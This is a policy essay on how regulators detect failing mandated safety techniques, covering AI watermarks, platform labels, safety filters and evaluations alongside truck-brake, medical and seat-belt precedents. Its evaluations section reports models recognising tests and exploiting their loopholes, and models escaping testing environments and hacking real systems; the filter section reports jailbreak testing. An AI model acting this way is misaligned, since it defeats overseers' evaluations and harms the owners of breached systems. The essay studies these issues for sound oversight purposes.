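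Marks can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe ways to make a genuine photograph appear AI-generated, or the reverse. This deception is easier when a tool reports only that AI was used than when it shows which part of the picture changed. The tool may correctly detect that AI was used on the file and still leave viewers with a false belief.

### Whether anyone applies the marks or reads them

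Before the European watermarking duty applied, many image generators did not add watermarks. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them and adequate deepfake labels in 8%. Because most of these companies had not adopted watermarks, the figures don't show how well watermarks work.

Making detection tools a legal requirement has not immediately made them widely available or reliable. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the public tools that California's law had just begun to require. They checked 13 companies with enough users to fall under the law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated tool. Only one of the other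 six companies had a tool that recognised all the images made by its own generator. When a detector misses an image from its own company's generator, the image's mark may be weak or missing, or the tool may be faulty, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

The signal can also be lost on platforms. Indicator audited five platforms twice by posting AI images and videos to them. In the first audit, in October 2025, the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. In the second, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their smaller test, with ten AI tools, six months later.

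| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | – | 7 of 17 |

The two columns come from different files and different generators, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, better watermarks alone are unlikely to explain Instagram's rise from one in seven to more than four in five. More likely, Instagram started reading signals it had ignored, or generators started adding signals it could read.

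In the September test, some AI labels were missing for reasons that had little to do with the technique. OpenAI's files carried signed metadata and a watermark. Instagram and X labelled both the image and the video. TikTok labelled neither, and YouTube, which received only the video, did not label it, although both platforms list C2PA metadata among the signals they use. Files from Google's Gemini carried the same types of signal and were labelled everywhere. Asking OpenAI for a stronger watermark would not address the cause of the missing labels.

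In March, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add C2PA metadata to images from its meta.ai site, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC points out that Meta AI does mark its images, in a metadata field that IPTC designed, and that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not reading that field. Reading the field carries a risk, because it is unsigned and anyone can edit it. Young and colleagues warn that platforms that display unsigned metadata may spread false information about where pictures came from. By September, TikTok labelled the one Meta AI image in the test, while X did not. Whether more platforms should read the field depends on whether false labels or missing labels do more damage.

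Platforms may eventually need the prescribed marks less if they can detect AI-generated content themselves. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and in September it labelled a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal that the researchers could find. But one video proves very little, and there is not yet good evidence that the marks are redundant. YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by its detector but not labels based on more reliable signals, which suggests that it still trusts the marks more than the detector.

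Viewers may also miss an AI label even when a post has one. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found were visible only in the post's description. The deepfakes in their sample had a median of 160,000 views.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks what a user asks and what the model answers, and blocks exchanges it classifies as dangerous. Like a watermark detector, it can make two kinds of error: letting harmful material through and refusing harmless requests. Developers can always reduce one error rate by accepting a higher rate of the other, so a filter's performance can be judged only when both rates are reported.

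*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures both refusals and resistance to attack for a filter that Anthropic built. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, its developers ran the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what the filter would have refused without affecting users. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless requests refused was at most about that. Testers trying to get past the filter found one serious weakness per roughly 198,000 attempts. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on every prohibited question, that could get answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The filter added 3.5% to computing costs.

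These numbers are impressive for a developer's own test, but they cover only one model in one month. A rate per attempt also overstates a filter's protection if attackers can try many times or share what they find, since one success may be enough.

In June 2026 the Trump administration said that Claude Fable, an Anthropic model then offline, could return once Anthropic blocked a way around its filters. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173*, a weekly commentary on AI, that no such fix was possible, because a model that can write secure code has the same skills whether the user wants to defend a system or attack one. In his view, Anthropic could stop trying to block these coding requests or remove much of the model's ability to code, but it could not build a filter that separated the two uses.

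Mowshowitz's argument is strongest where harmful and harmless requests look the same. A filter can only act on differences it can detect, and a security engineer and a criminal may type the same question. If that is right, a law requiring filters to stop misuse of coding models would demand something filters have never been able to do, much like a law requiring a watermark on recited statutes. The argument is weaker where dangerous requests are distinctive, and the low error rates in the January paper suggest that such areas exist. It also assumes that the filter has only the request to go on, but a company could check who is asking and let verified security professionals do what it refuses to others.

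On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

The damage a model could do if one harmful request got through had grown, though nothing in that statement implies that the filters had got worse. A filter with a constant error rate becomes less adequate as the model behind it becomes more capable, even if attackers learn nothing new. A filter could therefore have met a fixed error rate set by a rule in January 2026 and still have been too weak, in its own maker's view, to release in November. Anthropic's decision was voluntary and costly, which makes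 it more credible evidence than a favourable test result, although the company also wants Congress to adopt rules that resemble its own practice.

### Evaluations

Required evaluations, unlike the other techniques, protect nobody directly. They help only if they predict how a model will behave after release and someone acts on the results. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This behavior makes evaluations less effective as the technology changes, and dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

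A more concrete kind of failure emerged in the summer of 2026. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped internal testing environments, and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Testing is still useful, since the companies learned something important about their models. But a rule that requires more adversarial testing without specifying how securely a company must isolate the model could increase the risk that the testing is meant to reveal.

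One response is to watch models outside the scripted test. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes that legislation require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already brought in the AI evaluators METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on these terms. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Embedded evaluators can notice behaviour that a fixed set of questions misses and see when a company ignores its own results. They still depend on the company for access, and nobody has yet published evidence that their predictions are better.

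A test can also pass a useless technique because of how it adds up the results. Tamim and Khan scored three text watermarks on 12 criteria, such as repeatability, peer review and documentation, with 60 points available and 40 needed for conditional approval. Points from other criteria brought Unigram to exactly 40, although its detector missed 25 of the 30 marked texts and every mark it did find disappeared after paraphrasing. A regulator that had written this scorecard into a rule would have conditionally approved the watermark with the worst detection rate and rejected the other two.

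## How regulators find out that a required technique has failed

Researchers, journalists and the companies themselves produced most of the test results on AI watermarks, labels and filters, and few of them had any duty to report those results to a regulator. Older safety rules suggest that regulators learn of failures slowly under these conditions. In the 1970s a US agency required truck brakes that often did not work, and it learned this mainly from the industry, part of which was suing it. Hospitals followed two quality measures for years before large trials found that patients treated to those standards were more likely to die.

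### Where the chain breaks

Before a regulator can act on a failure, other people have to use the technique as intended, record what happened, and compare that with what would have happened without it. The result then has to reach whoever can change the rule.

People who find a device annoying or dangerous may switch it off without telling anyone, so the agency ends up judging a technique that is no longer in use. Records may also leave the device out. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that when US officials wanted to evaluate antilock brakes on trucks, they planned to add a form to state crash reports to record whether the truck had them. They expected to collect the form for about 10,000 tractor-trailer crashes.

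An agency that keeps no records of its own depends on reports from the firms it regulates. Those firms know the most, but their interests conflict because the maker of a device has reason to vouch for it and a company that has to buy it has reason to complain.

A universal mandate removes the group that would show whether a technique works, and that comparison is the hardest evidence to recover. If every new truck must have a safety device from a certain date, the only trucks without it are old ones, which differ in their condition and probably in the routes they drive. If crashes then fall, the device may be the reason, or newer trucks may be safer for other reasons.

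Regulators can find some failures without a comparison. An inspector can test whether a brake computer switches on or whether a detector recognises a watermark. But inspecting the device can't show whether the brakes prevent crashes or the watermarks prevent deception. The truck rule went wrong mainly because nobody inspected enough devices. In the hospital cases, the treatments worked as designed, and only a comparison could reveal the harm.

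### Antilock brakes on American trucks

In 1975 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety rules, began to enforce a new braking standard for trucks, trailers and buses with air brakes. Vehicles had to stop from 60 miles an hour within a set distance, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel "more than momentarily". The standard was outcome-based on paper, since it named no device. But the distances were far shorter than big trucks had managed before, so manufacturers fitted stronger front brakes. To keep the wheels from locking, they added antilock devices, small computers that sense when a wheel is about to lock and briefly release the brake. NHTSA denied that the standard required antilock. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), which struck down part of the standard, the Ninth Circuit concluded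 that in practice manufacturers could not comply without it.

Complaints about the antilock devices began in early 1974, before the standard took effect. NHTSA replied that it had investigated the main manufacturers and found millions of miles of use, a malfunction rate similar to that of other truck equipment, and no highway accidents attributable to the device. This was weak reassurance because manufacturers had to report safety defects to NHTSA, but truck operators did not always tell the manufacturers about them. And a lack of accidents blamed on the device means little if crash investigators cannot easily tell whether it was working.

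Some antilock warning lights flashed continuously, and drivers or fleet managers disconnected them. Others stayed off when the system had failed. Radio interference made some devices malfunction without warning. Greyhound, the bus company, expected the antilock devices to endanger its passengers and disconnected them when its new buses arrived.

Three spot checks gave a rough idea of how many devices were failing. General Motors told NHTSA in April 1974 that 59% of the systems it had checked were not working. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, testified in October 1975 that 65% of the devices on its trailers malfunctioned. It checked again in March 1976, at the request of a House subcommittee, and found that 48% did. The judges acknowledged that the number of vehicles was small. General Motors made its check almost a year before the standard applied to trucks. None of the three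 checks used a random sample of the country's trucks, and the truckers' trade association was one of the parties suing NHTSA.

NHTSA had little evidence to counter these figures. Its lawyers admitted in July 1976 that it had done no compliance testing since the standard took effect more than a year earlier. Before the standard took effect, its only reliability testing of the new systems was part of a study it had commissioned, which left out stops at higher speeds. In the summer of 1975 it tested three tractor-trailers. Even if half the devices in the country had not been working, three trucks picked at random would all have passed one time in eight.

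In April 1978 the court struck down the 60-mph stopping distances and barred NHTSA from enforcing a standard that required antilock until it had better evidence from vehicles in use. The judges held that NHTSA had to make reasonably sure that its rules did not make the roads more dangerous than before, so they could rule against it without finding that the new trucks were crashing more often. They reasoned that a truck with strong front brakes and a failed antilock device might be less safe than an old truck. They found that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect", and that NHTSA had abused its discretion by failing to test more thoroughly after so many warnings.

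In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a November 1978 letter to a trailer maker, Levin (1978) conceded on behalf of NHTSA that the requirements had been invalid since 1975 and that workshops could therefore disconnect the devices. He also wrote that the agency did not agree with the court that antilock systems could reduce safety. Three years after the standard took effect, the court and the agency could still disagree about this because nobody had collected the data to settle it.

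Manufacturers largely stopped making antilock brakes for heavy vehicles in the United States. A-C Sparkplug made about 180,000 units a year before the ruling and about 500 in 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). European manufacturers kept making them, and by 1987 about 1.5 million trucks and tractors in Western Europe had antilock brakes. Surveys of companies that used them suggested one or two component failures per 1,000 vehicles a month.

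NHTSA then did the work the court had found missing. Between 1988 and 1993 it tracked 200 truck tractors with antilock brakes and 88 without, along with 50 trailers that had them and 35 that did not. On-board recorders monitored the devices, and researchers regularly interviewed drivers and mechanics. Over two years the 200 antilock-equipped tractors covered nearly 40 million miles. About 63% needed some work on the antilock system, but three-quarters of the jobs were only inspections or adjustments, and maintenance costs rose by less than 1%. The researchers also found faults like those drivers had experienced in 1975. Installers had miswired the warning lamps on 23 tractors, and one supplier's system produced 61% of the intermittent warnings, many of them false alarms. That supplier has since modified its system.

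The American Trucking Associations, the trade body that had sued in 1975, objected that real failure rates were higher than those in NHTSA's programme. It may have been right, because companies that take part in a government study may maintain their trucks better than most. But NHTSA no longer had to rely on either side's claims. In March 1995 it issued a rule that explicitly required antilock brakes, starting with tractors built from March 1997. The new rule did not require the powerful front brakes of the 1970s, so if the antilock device failed, the driver still had ordinary brakes. It also required a warning lamp in the cab for the truck's own system and, on trucks that tow, another for the trailer's.

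The 1975 mandate for antilock brakes on trucks was premature, but the idea behind it was sound. While a required technique is failing, regulators can look for signs that its underlying idea is still sound. In the 1970s NHTSA noticed that many of the new trucks handled well and others did not, which pointed to poor production more than to a mistaken principle. Most of the complaints were about wiring, valves and false signals, which engineers could fix. The judges wrote that antilock would improve safety "when perfected". If every maker's version had failed in the same way, or if working devices had still led to more crashes, waiting for better engineering would have made little sense.

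### Beta-blockers and tight glucose control

Quality measures are targets that official and professional bodies use to score hospitals. They are not statutes, but *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) treats them as mandates because they affect a hospital's income and reputation.

One such measure concerned beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Doctors hoped that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans stopped a trial of the drugs early, reporting a very large survival benefit. Two years later the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality rated the treatment second among all practices that protect surgical patients from death, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. Other national bodies then made it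 a quality measure.

In *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)*, Devereaux, Yang and colleagues (2008) randomly gave 8,351 patients in 190 hospitals either a beta-blocker or a placebo, starting a few hours before surgery and continuing for 30 days. The drug reduced heart attacks from 5.7% of patients to 4.2%, but it raised strokes from 0.5% to 1.0% and deaths from 2.3% to 3.1%. For every 1,000 patients treated, it prevented about 15 heart attacks and caused about eight deaths and five strokes.

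The drug passed the trial's main test, a combined count of heart-related deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and cardiac arrests. These occurred in 5.8% of patients who were given the drug and 6.9% of those who were not. A regulator who tracked only the problem the drug was meant to solve would have reported a success. A single hospital could not have noticed the harm either, because among 1,000 patients it would have seen about 31 deaths instead of 23, and chance alone often moves a count of 23 up or down by about five.

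The trial left out patients who were already taking beta-blockers, so it is evidence against starting the drugs before surgery, not against continuing them. It also left out patients whose doctors planned to prescribe them, so the researchers would have had nobody to enrol if every doctor had followed the quality measure.

European and American heart associations kept recommending beta-blockers after the trial. The US agency amended its 2001 advice in 2013, and the European Society of Cardiology did not advise against starting the drugs before low- and intermediate-risk surgery until 2014, six years after the trial.

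Research misconduct explains part of the delay. Poldermans had continued to publish favourable trials, and in a 2008 *Lancet* commentary on the new results, he and Fleisher suggested that experienced physicians could avoid the low blood pressure that might have caused the extra strokes and deaths. Both chaired guideline committees, though they noted that the views were their own. In September 2012 Erasmus Medical Center, where Poldermans had worked, found several instances of scientific misconduct in how researchers had collected, analysed and presented the data for his group of trials. A 2013 pooled analysis of more than 10,000 patients found that starting beta-blockers before surgery significantly increased deaths. Still, the guideline committees had access to a larger and better trial from 2008 and could have given it more weight without a misconduct inquiry.

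The other measure set a target for blood sugar. Severe illness raises blood sugar, and patients with high levels die more often. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit reported that using insulin to keep levels between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre reduced deaths. A second trial at the same hospital, among 1,200 non-surgical patients, found no reduction in deaths. Many professional bodies nevertheless recommended tight control, mainly because of these two trials, and hospitals adopted it fairly quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. Tight control became a quality measure for surgical patients and then spread to other intensive care patients.

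*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which compared tight blood sugar control with a looser target of 180 or less. The trial enrolled 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals between December 2004 and November 2008. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, against 24.9% of the others. Blood sugar fell dangerously low in 6.8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. Almost nine in ten patients came from Australia or New Zealand. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that intensive care units there had not adopted tight control, despite the recommendations of the time. The trial could therefore compare the new target with ordinary care.

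This time guidance changed quickly, but what doctors did changed much less. Two American specialist bodies loosened their target in 2009, according to *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, and the American College of Physicians (ACP) advised against tight control in 2011. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) tracked practice in the United States before and after both trials. It covered more than 300,000 patients in 113 intensive care units from 2001 to 2012, according to a summary by ACP (2015). Doctors tightened control gradually after the trial that favoured doing so and changed little after the trial that found harm, although Niven (2015), in *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine*, judged the second trial more rigorous.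 A regulator can therefore learn that a technique has failed, and withdraw its advice, while people keep using it.

*ICU Glycemic Control* (2009), a physician's commentary from the Society of Hospital Medicine, appeared within a week of the glucose trial. It described a pattern in which a striking study leads national organisations to adopt a measure that later studies find useless or dangerous. A regulator could break this pattern by asking for a second trial at a different hospital before making the measure compulsory.

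Unlike the truck brakes, both treatments did what they were meant to do. Beta-blockers prevented heart attacks, and insulin lowered blood sugar. Better manufacturing would not have helped, because the harm came from the intended effect or from side effects that went with it. Similarly, if every AI image carried a watermark that detectors read perfectly, and viewers then believed every unmarked fake, testing the detector would not reveal the problem.

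### Monitoring that keeps a comparison

Regulators can most easily set up a comparison before a rule reaches everyone. If the rule starts on different dates for different groups, they can use the groups still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose a labelling rule reaches half of a country's platforms in January and the other half in July. By June, complaints about deceptive images have fallen from 100 a week to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 90 in the second. The rule appears to have prevented 10 complaints a week, not 20, because complaints also fell by 10 in the group without it.

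Staggering a requirement's start dates shows whether a technique works only if the groups are alike, and the best way to ensure that is to assign the order at random. NHTSA staggered its antilock mandate by type of vehicle, with tractors first in 1997, air-braked trailers and single-unit trucks in 1998, and vehicles with hydraulic brakes in 1999. A regulator cannot learn much from comparing tractors with trailers. The EU's grace period for older AI generators had a similar flaw, because new and old generators also differ in how realistic their images are and who uses them.

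Regulators can compare companies that must use a technique with an exempt group for as long as the exemption lasts. Canada's air-brake standard came into force later than the American one and had no stopping-distance or no-lockup requirement, so Canadian trucks could have provided a comparison in the 1970s. California's AI Transparency Act initially exempted generators with fewer than a million monthly users, but these are probably too different from the large ones to provide a good comparison. Comparisons between countries are more useful, provided that companies use the technique only where it is required. Claude's text carries Anthropic's watermark everywhere, so comparing Claude's European users with its users elsewhere can't show what Europe's rule achieves.

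A regulator could allow each provider to leave a small random share of output unmarked, and compare how people treat marked and unmarked output. Google did something similar when it compared user feedback on live Gemini responses with and without a watermark. A law that requires marking all of a model's output would need an exception to permit this experiment. The exception would let some unmarked content circulate, but a share of 1% would be small compared with what detectors already miss.

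Regulators can answer the simpler question of whether the device works at all by auditing at random. If one device in ten is dead, an inspector who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one dead device. Estimating the share of dead devices takes a larger sample, but 400 randomly chosen trucks would have given NHTSA the national figure to within about five percentage points. That would have cost little compared with the $1,200 to $1,500 that witnesses said antilock brakes added to the price of each truck.

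Audits also protect the data. Investigators in the beta-blocker trial checked incoming records centrally for odd patterns, and sent independent monitors to every hospital with 40 or more participants and any others that looked unusual. The monitors compared randomly chosen patients' records with the original charts. These checks exposed fraudulent data on 947 patients in Iran and Colombia, and the investigators excluded all of them before they knew the results.

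Independent testing matters most when only the developer holds the key to the technique, as with the text watermarks in Claude and Gemini. A regulator could require each provider to give an outside laboratory matched samples of marked and unmarked output and access to the detector. The laboratory should choose the prompts, because a provider could otherwise select long, flowing answers that carry a strong signal.

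If a regulator has kept no comparison, it can sometimes build one afterwards. In his evaluation of the second antilock mandate, Allen (2010), in *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, separated crashes that antilock might have prevented, such as jackknifing, from crashes that it could not have affected, such as when another vehicle hits a truck from behind. He then compared the balance between the two in newer tractors, which had to have antilock, and older ones, which mostly did not:

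effectiveness = 1 − (R₁ / C₁) / (R₀ / C₀)

R counts the relevant crashes, meaning those that antilock brakes might have prevented, and C counts the others, with 1 for newer tractors and 0 for older ones. If newer tractors had 94 relevant crashes for every 100 others, and older tractors had 100 for every 100, the brakes would have prevented 6% of the relevant crashes. The method cancels out anything that affects both kinds of crash equally, such as how many miles a truck drives.

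Allen first estimated that antilock brakes reduced the crashes they could influence by 13%, the median for seven states. Adjusting for the age of the tractor lowered the estimate to 6%, or about 3% of all police-reported crashes. The reduction in fatal crashes was 2% and not statistically significant. Allen warned that these figures could understate the benefit, because some older tractors already had antilock brakes and an unknown share of the newer ones had systems that did not work. Thirty-five years after the first mandate took effect, NHTSA still did not know how many of the systems on the road were working.

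### Whether to keep a doubtful rule

A regulator often has to decide before the evidence is complete. In 2011 William B. Trescott petitioned NHTSA to drop the antilock requirement, and NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011). The petition relied partly on Allen's report, including its finding of an 11% rise in fatal crashes on fast rural roads among tractors with antilock brakes. The same report found fewer crashes overall, so each side could find support in it.

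Some invented numbers make the choice clearer. Suppose that a technique brings a benefit of 100 a year if it works and costs 20 a year whether it works or not. If it does not work, it also does 30 of harm through false assurance, because people trust a signal that means nothing. With *p* as the chance that it works, the expected value of keeping the rule for a year is

100p − 30(1 − p) − 20 = 130p − 50.

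Dropping the rule is worth zero, so the regulator should keep it as long as *p*, the probability that the technique works, is above 50/130, or about 38%. In general, the threshold is (cost + harm) / (benefit + harm). The rule can be worth keeping even if the technique probably doesn't work, as long as a working technique would do enough good.

The same sum applies if *p* is the share of devices that work. The three truck spot checks imply that 35%, 41% and 52% of devices were working. With these invented values, the regulator should drop the mandate at 35% but keep it at 41% or 52%, so a national decision could depend on which company's trailers someone happened to inspect. The harm matters just as much. If a dead antilock device combined with powerful front brakes did 100 of harm instead of 30, the threshold would rise to 60%, and the regulator should drop the mandate at all three figures.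 That is close to the court's reasoning in 1978.

How much new evidence should change *p* depends on the study. Suppose a regulator is 70% confident that a technique works, and a study finds no effect. If the study would detect a real benefit 80% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time, the regulator's confidence should fall to 33%, which is low enough to drop the rule. If the study was so small that it would detect a real benefit only 40% of the time, the same result should lower confidence only to 60%, and the rule should stay. Allen's finding of no significant change in fatal crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how likely his data were to reveal a real change.

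The same figures can be used to estimate how much testing is worth. If *p* is 50%, keeping the rule is worth 15 a year. A regulator who first learned for certain whether the technique worked would keep the rule only if it did, for an expected gain of half of 80, or 40. That information is therefore worth up to 25 in a single year, which is more than the rule itself costs. At 90% confidence it is worth only 5. Regulators should spend most on testing the techniques they are least sure whether to keep. NHTSA had such a technique in 1975 and tested only three trucks.

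Dropping a rule may also cause a loss that the simple sum leaves out. About a dozen companies were ready to supply antilock devices in 1975, but only three groups remained by the late 1990s, according to Roads & Bridges' *As Easy as ABS* (2000). Suppose that losing those suppliers and their experience is worth 15. The threshold for keeping the rule then falls from 38% to 27%. A company could easily exaggerate that loss to protect a market the law created for it, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the technique is improving before giving the loss much weight.

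## Changing or repealing the rule

A regulator may lack the power to remove a required technique. If a statute names the technique, only the legislature can remove it. An agency can change a requirement it wrote under a statute, but it has to follow a set procedure, and a court may examine its reasons. Codes of practice and guidance are easier to rewrite, but rewriting them does not cancel the legal duty they explain.

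| Legal form | Who can change it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| US statute | Congress or the state legislature | No fixed time. Congress outlawed one car safety device about a year after it became common in new cars. |
| US agency rule | The agency, after public notice and comment | NHTSA needed about eight months to withdraw its automatic-restraint rule in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal. |
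| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the 2026 amendments |
| Details that the AI Act lets the Commission adjust | The Commission, by delegated act | Up to six months for objections once the Commission has adopted the change |
| EU code of practice | The Commission can replace an inadequate code with binding common rules | No deadline |
| Harmonised standard | The Commission can withdraw its legal effect after a formal objection | No deadline |
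| Guidance | The body that issued it | Usually no formal procedure |

In most of the cases below, officials took much longer to start the procedure than to complete it.

### What an American agency must consider first

The leading American case on withdrawing a safety rule is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court decision written by Justice Byron White. It concerned Standard 208, NHTSA's rule on protecting people in a crash. In 1967 the rule required only seat belts, and too few people wore them. NHTSA then turned to "passive" devices that work without any action by the occupant, namely airbags and automatic belts, which are fixed to the door and close around the passenger.

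Congress had already removed one technique from this rule. For cars built from August 1973, makers could temporarily comply by installing ordinary belts and an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the belts were fastened. Most makers planned to use the interlock, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it or accepting it as a way to comply. Legislatures don't face this kind of pressure over harms that nobody notices, such as the extra deaths from beta-blockers.

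Earlier in the year of the ban, NHTSA had agreed that automatic belts could have an ordinary buckle, provided that an interlock and a buzzer discouraged people from leaving them undone. As a side effect of the ban, NHTSA dropped that condition but still allowed the buckle. Makers could then comply with a rule requiring automatic protection by installing a belt that a driver could unhook once and never use again.

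When NHTSA issued a new version of the rule in 1977, it expected 60% of new cars to have airbags and 40% to have automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, nearly all of them detachable. NHTSA decided it could not count on belt use rising by even five percentage points, while the rule would cost about $1 billion. It also feared an expensive failure would turn the public against seat belts in general. That October it withdrew the whole requirement, and insurance companies sued.

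All nine justices found the withdrawal unlawful. The Court rejected the car makers' argument that it should review the repeal of a rule as lightly as a refusal to make one, because an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment and has to explain why. NHTSA had not explained why it ignored airbags, which it still considered effective. Even if detachable belts were useless, White wrote, that alone justified only an amendment to "disallow compliance by means of the one technology" that did not protect people. NHTSA did not have to consider every conceivable alternative, but it had to consider airbags because its own rule already listed them as a way to comply.

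The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. NHTSA had surveys showing that drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits wore automatic belts 84% of the time and manual ones 34% of the time. It discounted the surveys because the Rabbits had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted that NHTSA could discount them, but faulted it for overlooking inertia. A manual belt has to be fastened on every trip, while an automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. People who buckled up only sometimes might therefore wear belts much more often. The majority also found that NHTSA had failed to explain why it rejected automatic belts that could not be detached.

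The surveys included one group of cars without interlocks, the 1980 Chevettes. Belt use in them was 70% with automatic belts and 31% with manual ones. The appeal court had calculated that the rule would pay for itself if belt use rose by 13 points. Even if two-thirds of the 39-point gap came from unusually careful buyers, the remaining third would be 13 points. This rough calculation suggests that NHTSA gave up on the rule without investigating enough, though it does not prove that the rule would have paid for itself.

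Justice William Rehnquist, joined by three others, agreed with the majority about the airbags and dissented about the belts. He thought NHTSA had adequately explained that the behavior of people who chose to buy cars with interlocks is a poor guide to everyone else's. The change of policy seemed to him to follow from the election of a new president, which he considered a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to weigh costs and benefits differently, as long as it stayed within the law. His view has some force, because voters who elect a government to cut regulation expect it to do so, and courts are badly placed to predict how drivers will behave. But a mistake harms people in crashes whoever won the election, and the majority asked only for reasons, without dictating a result.

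The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, issued a new rule in July 1984 that again let makers choose between airbags and automatic belts, including detachable ones, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole considered requiring airbags but decided against it. She estimated that they would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace, and she expected public resistance. Airbags also had problems protecting small children who were out of position. She instead gave makers extra credit for cars that protected the driver with something other than belts. The rule would lapse if enough states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. New York challenged the rule and lost because the department had explained its decision this time.

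Under the 1977 rule, every new car would have had automatic protection by the 1984 model year. Under the 1984 rule, makers did not reach that point until September 1989, twenty years after the department first proposed the idea.

### Applying State Farm to a watermark

Suppose a US agency requires AI companies to mark images with either a watermark or signed metadata, and researchers then find that ordinary editing destroys the watermark. Under *State Farm* the agency could stop accepting watermarks. Before it dropped the marking duty, it would have to consider requiring signed metadata alone, and explain why if it chose not to. If it were unsure whether watermarks worked, it could still repeal the rule, but it would need to set out the evidence and would normally have to say why it did not look for more.

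The agency could also suspend or postpone the rule, as the Court noted NHTSA could have done while it studied an airbag mandate. Suspension takes less work than repeal if the technique turns out to be fixable, because the agency does not have to write the rule again.

The ruling gives rule-writers a reason to list more than one technique. If a rule accepts several watermark designs and one fails, the agency must consider the others, which it has already judged good enough. But the alternatives must be able to work on their own. The interlock ban removed the device that had made the detachable belt acceptable. AI marks could have a similar problem, since repealing the duty to keep signed records would also weaken the watermarks that point to them.

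*State Farm* limits agencies, not legislatures. California's hidden-mark requirement is a statute, so legislators can repeal it for any constitutional reason or for none. The ruling also does not prevent premature mandates, which courts police separately, as the truck brake case showed. Together, the two decisions mean that a US agency needs evidence both to impose a technique and to abandon one.

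### How the EU can change its AI rules

The marking duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act can be removed only by amending the Act. The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, and the resulting amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The original Act had taken more than three years from proposal to law. The amendments passed faster partly because many duties were due to start on 2 August.

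The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the amendments by saying that late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected, which has little to do with failed safeguards. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and created the grace period for older generators. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act overregulates, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only given itself more time. This is a fair description of what happened to the marking duty, since legislators had the chance to change the Article's four required qualities and left them all as they were.

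The Commission can change some details more easily by delegated act, an instrument for altering the non-essential parts of a law. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. But the Act lists the articles the Commission may adjust this way, and the list doesn't include Article 50 on marking or Article 55 on evaluating the most powerful models.

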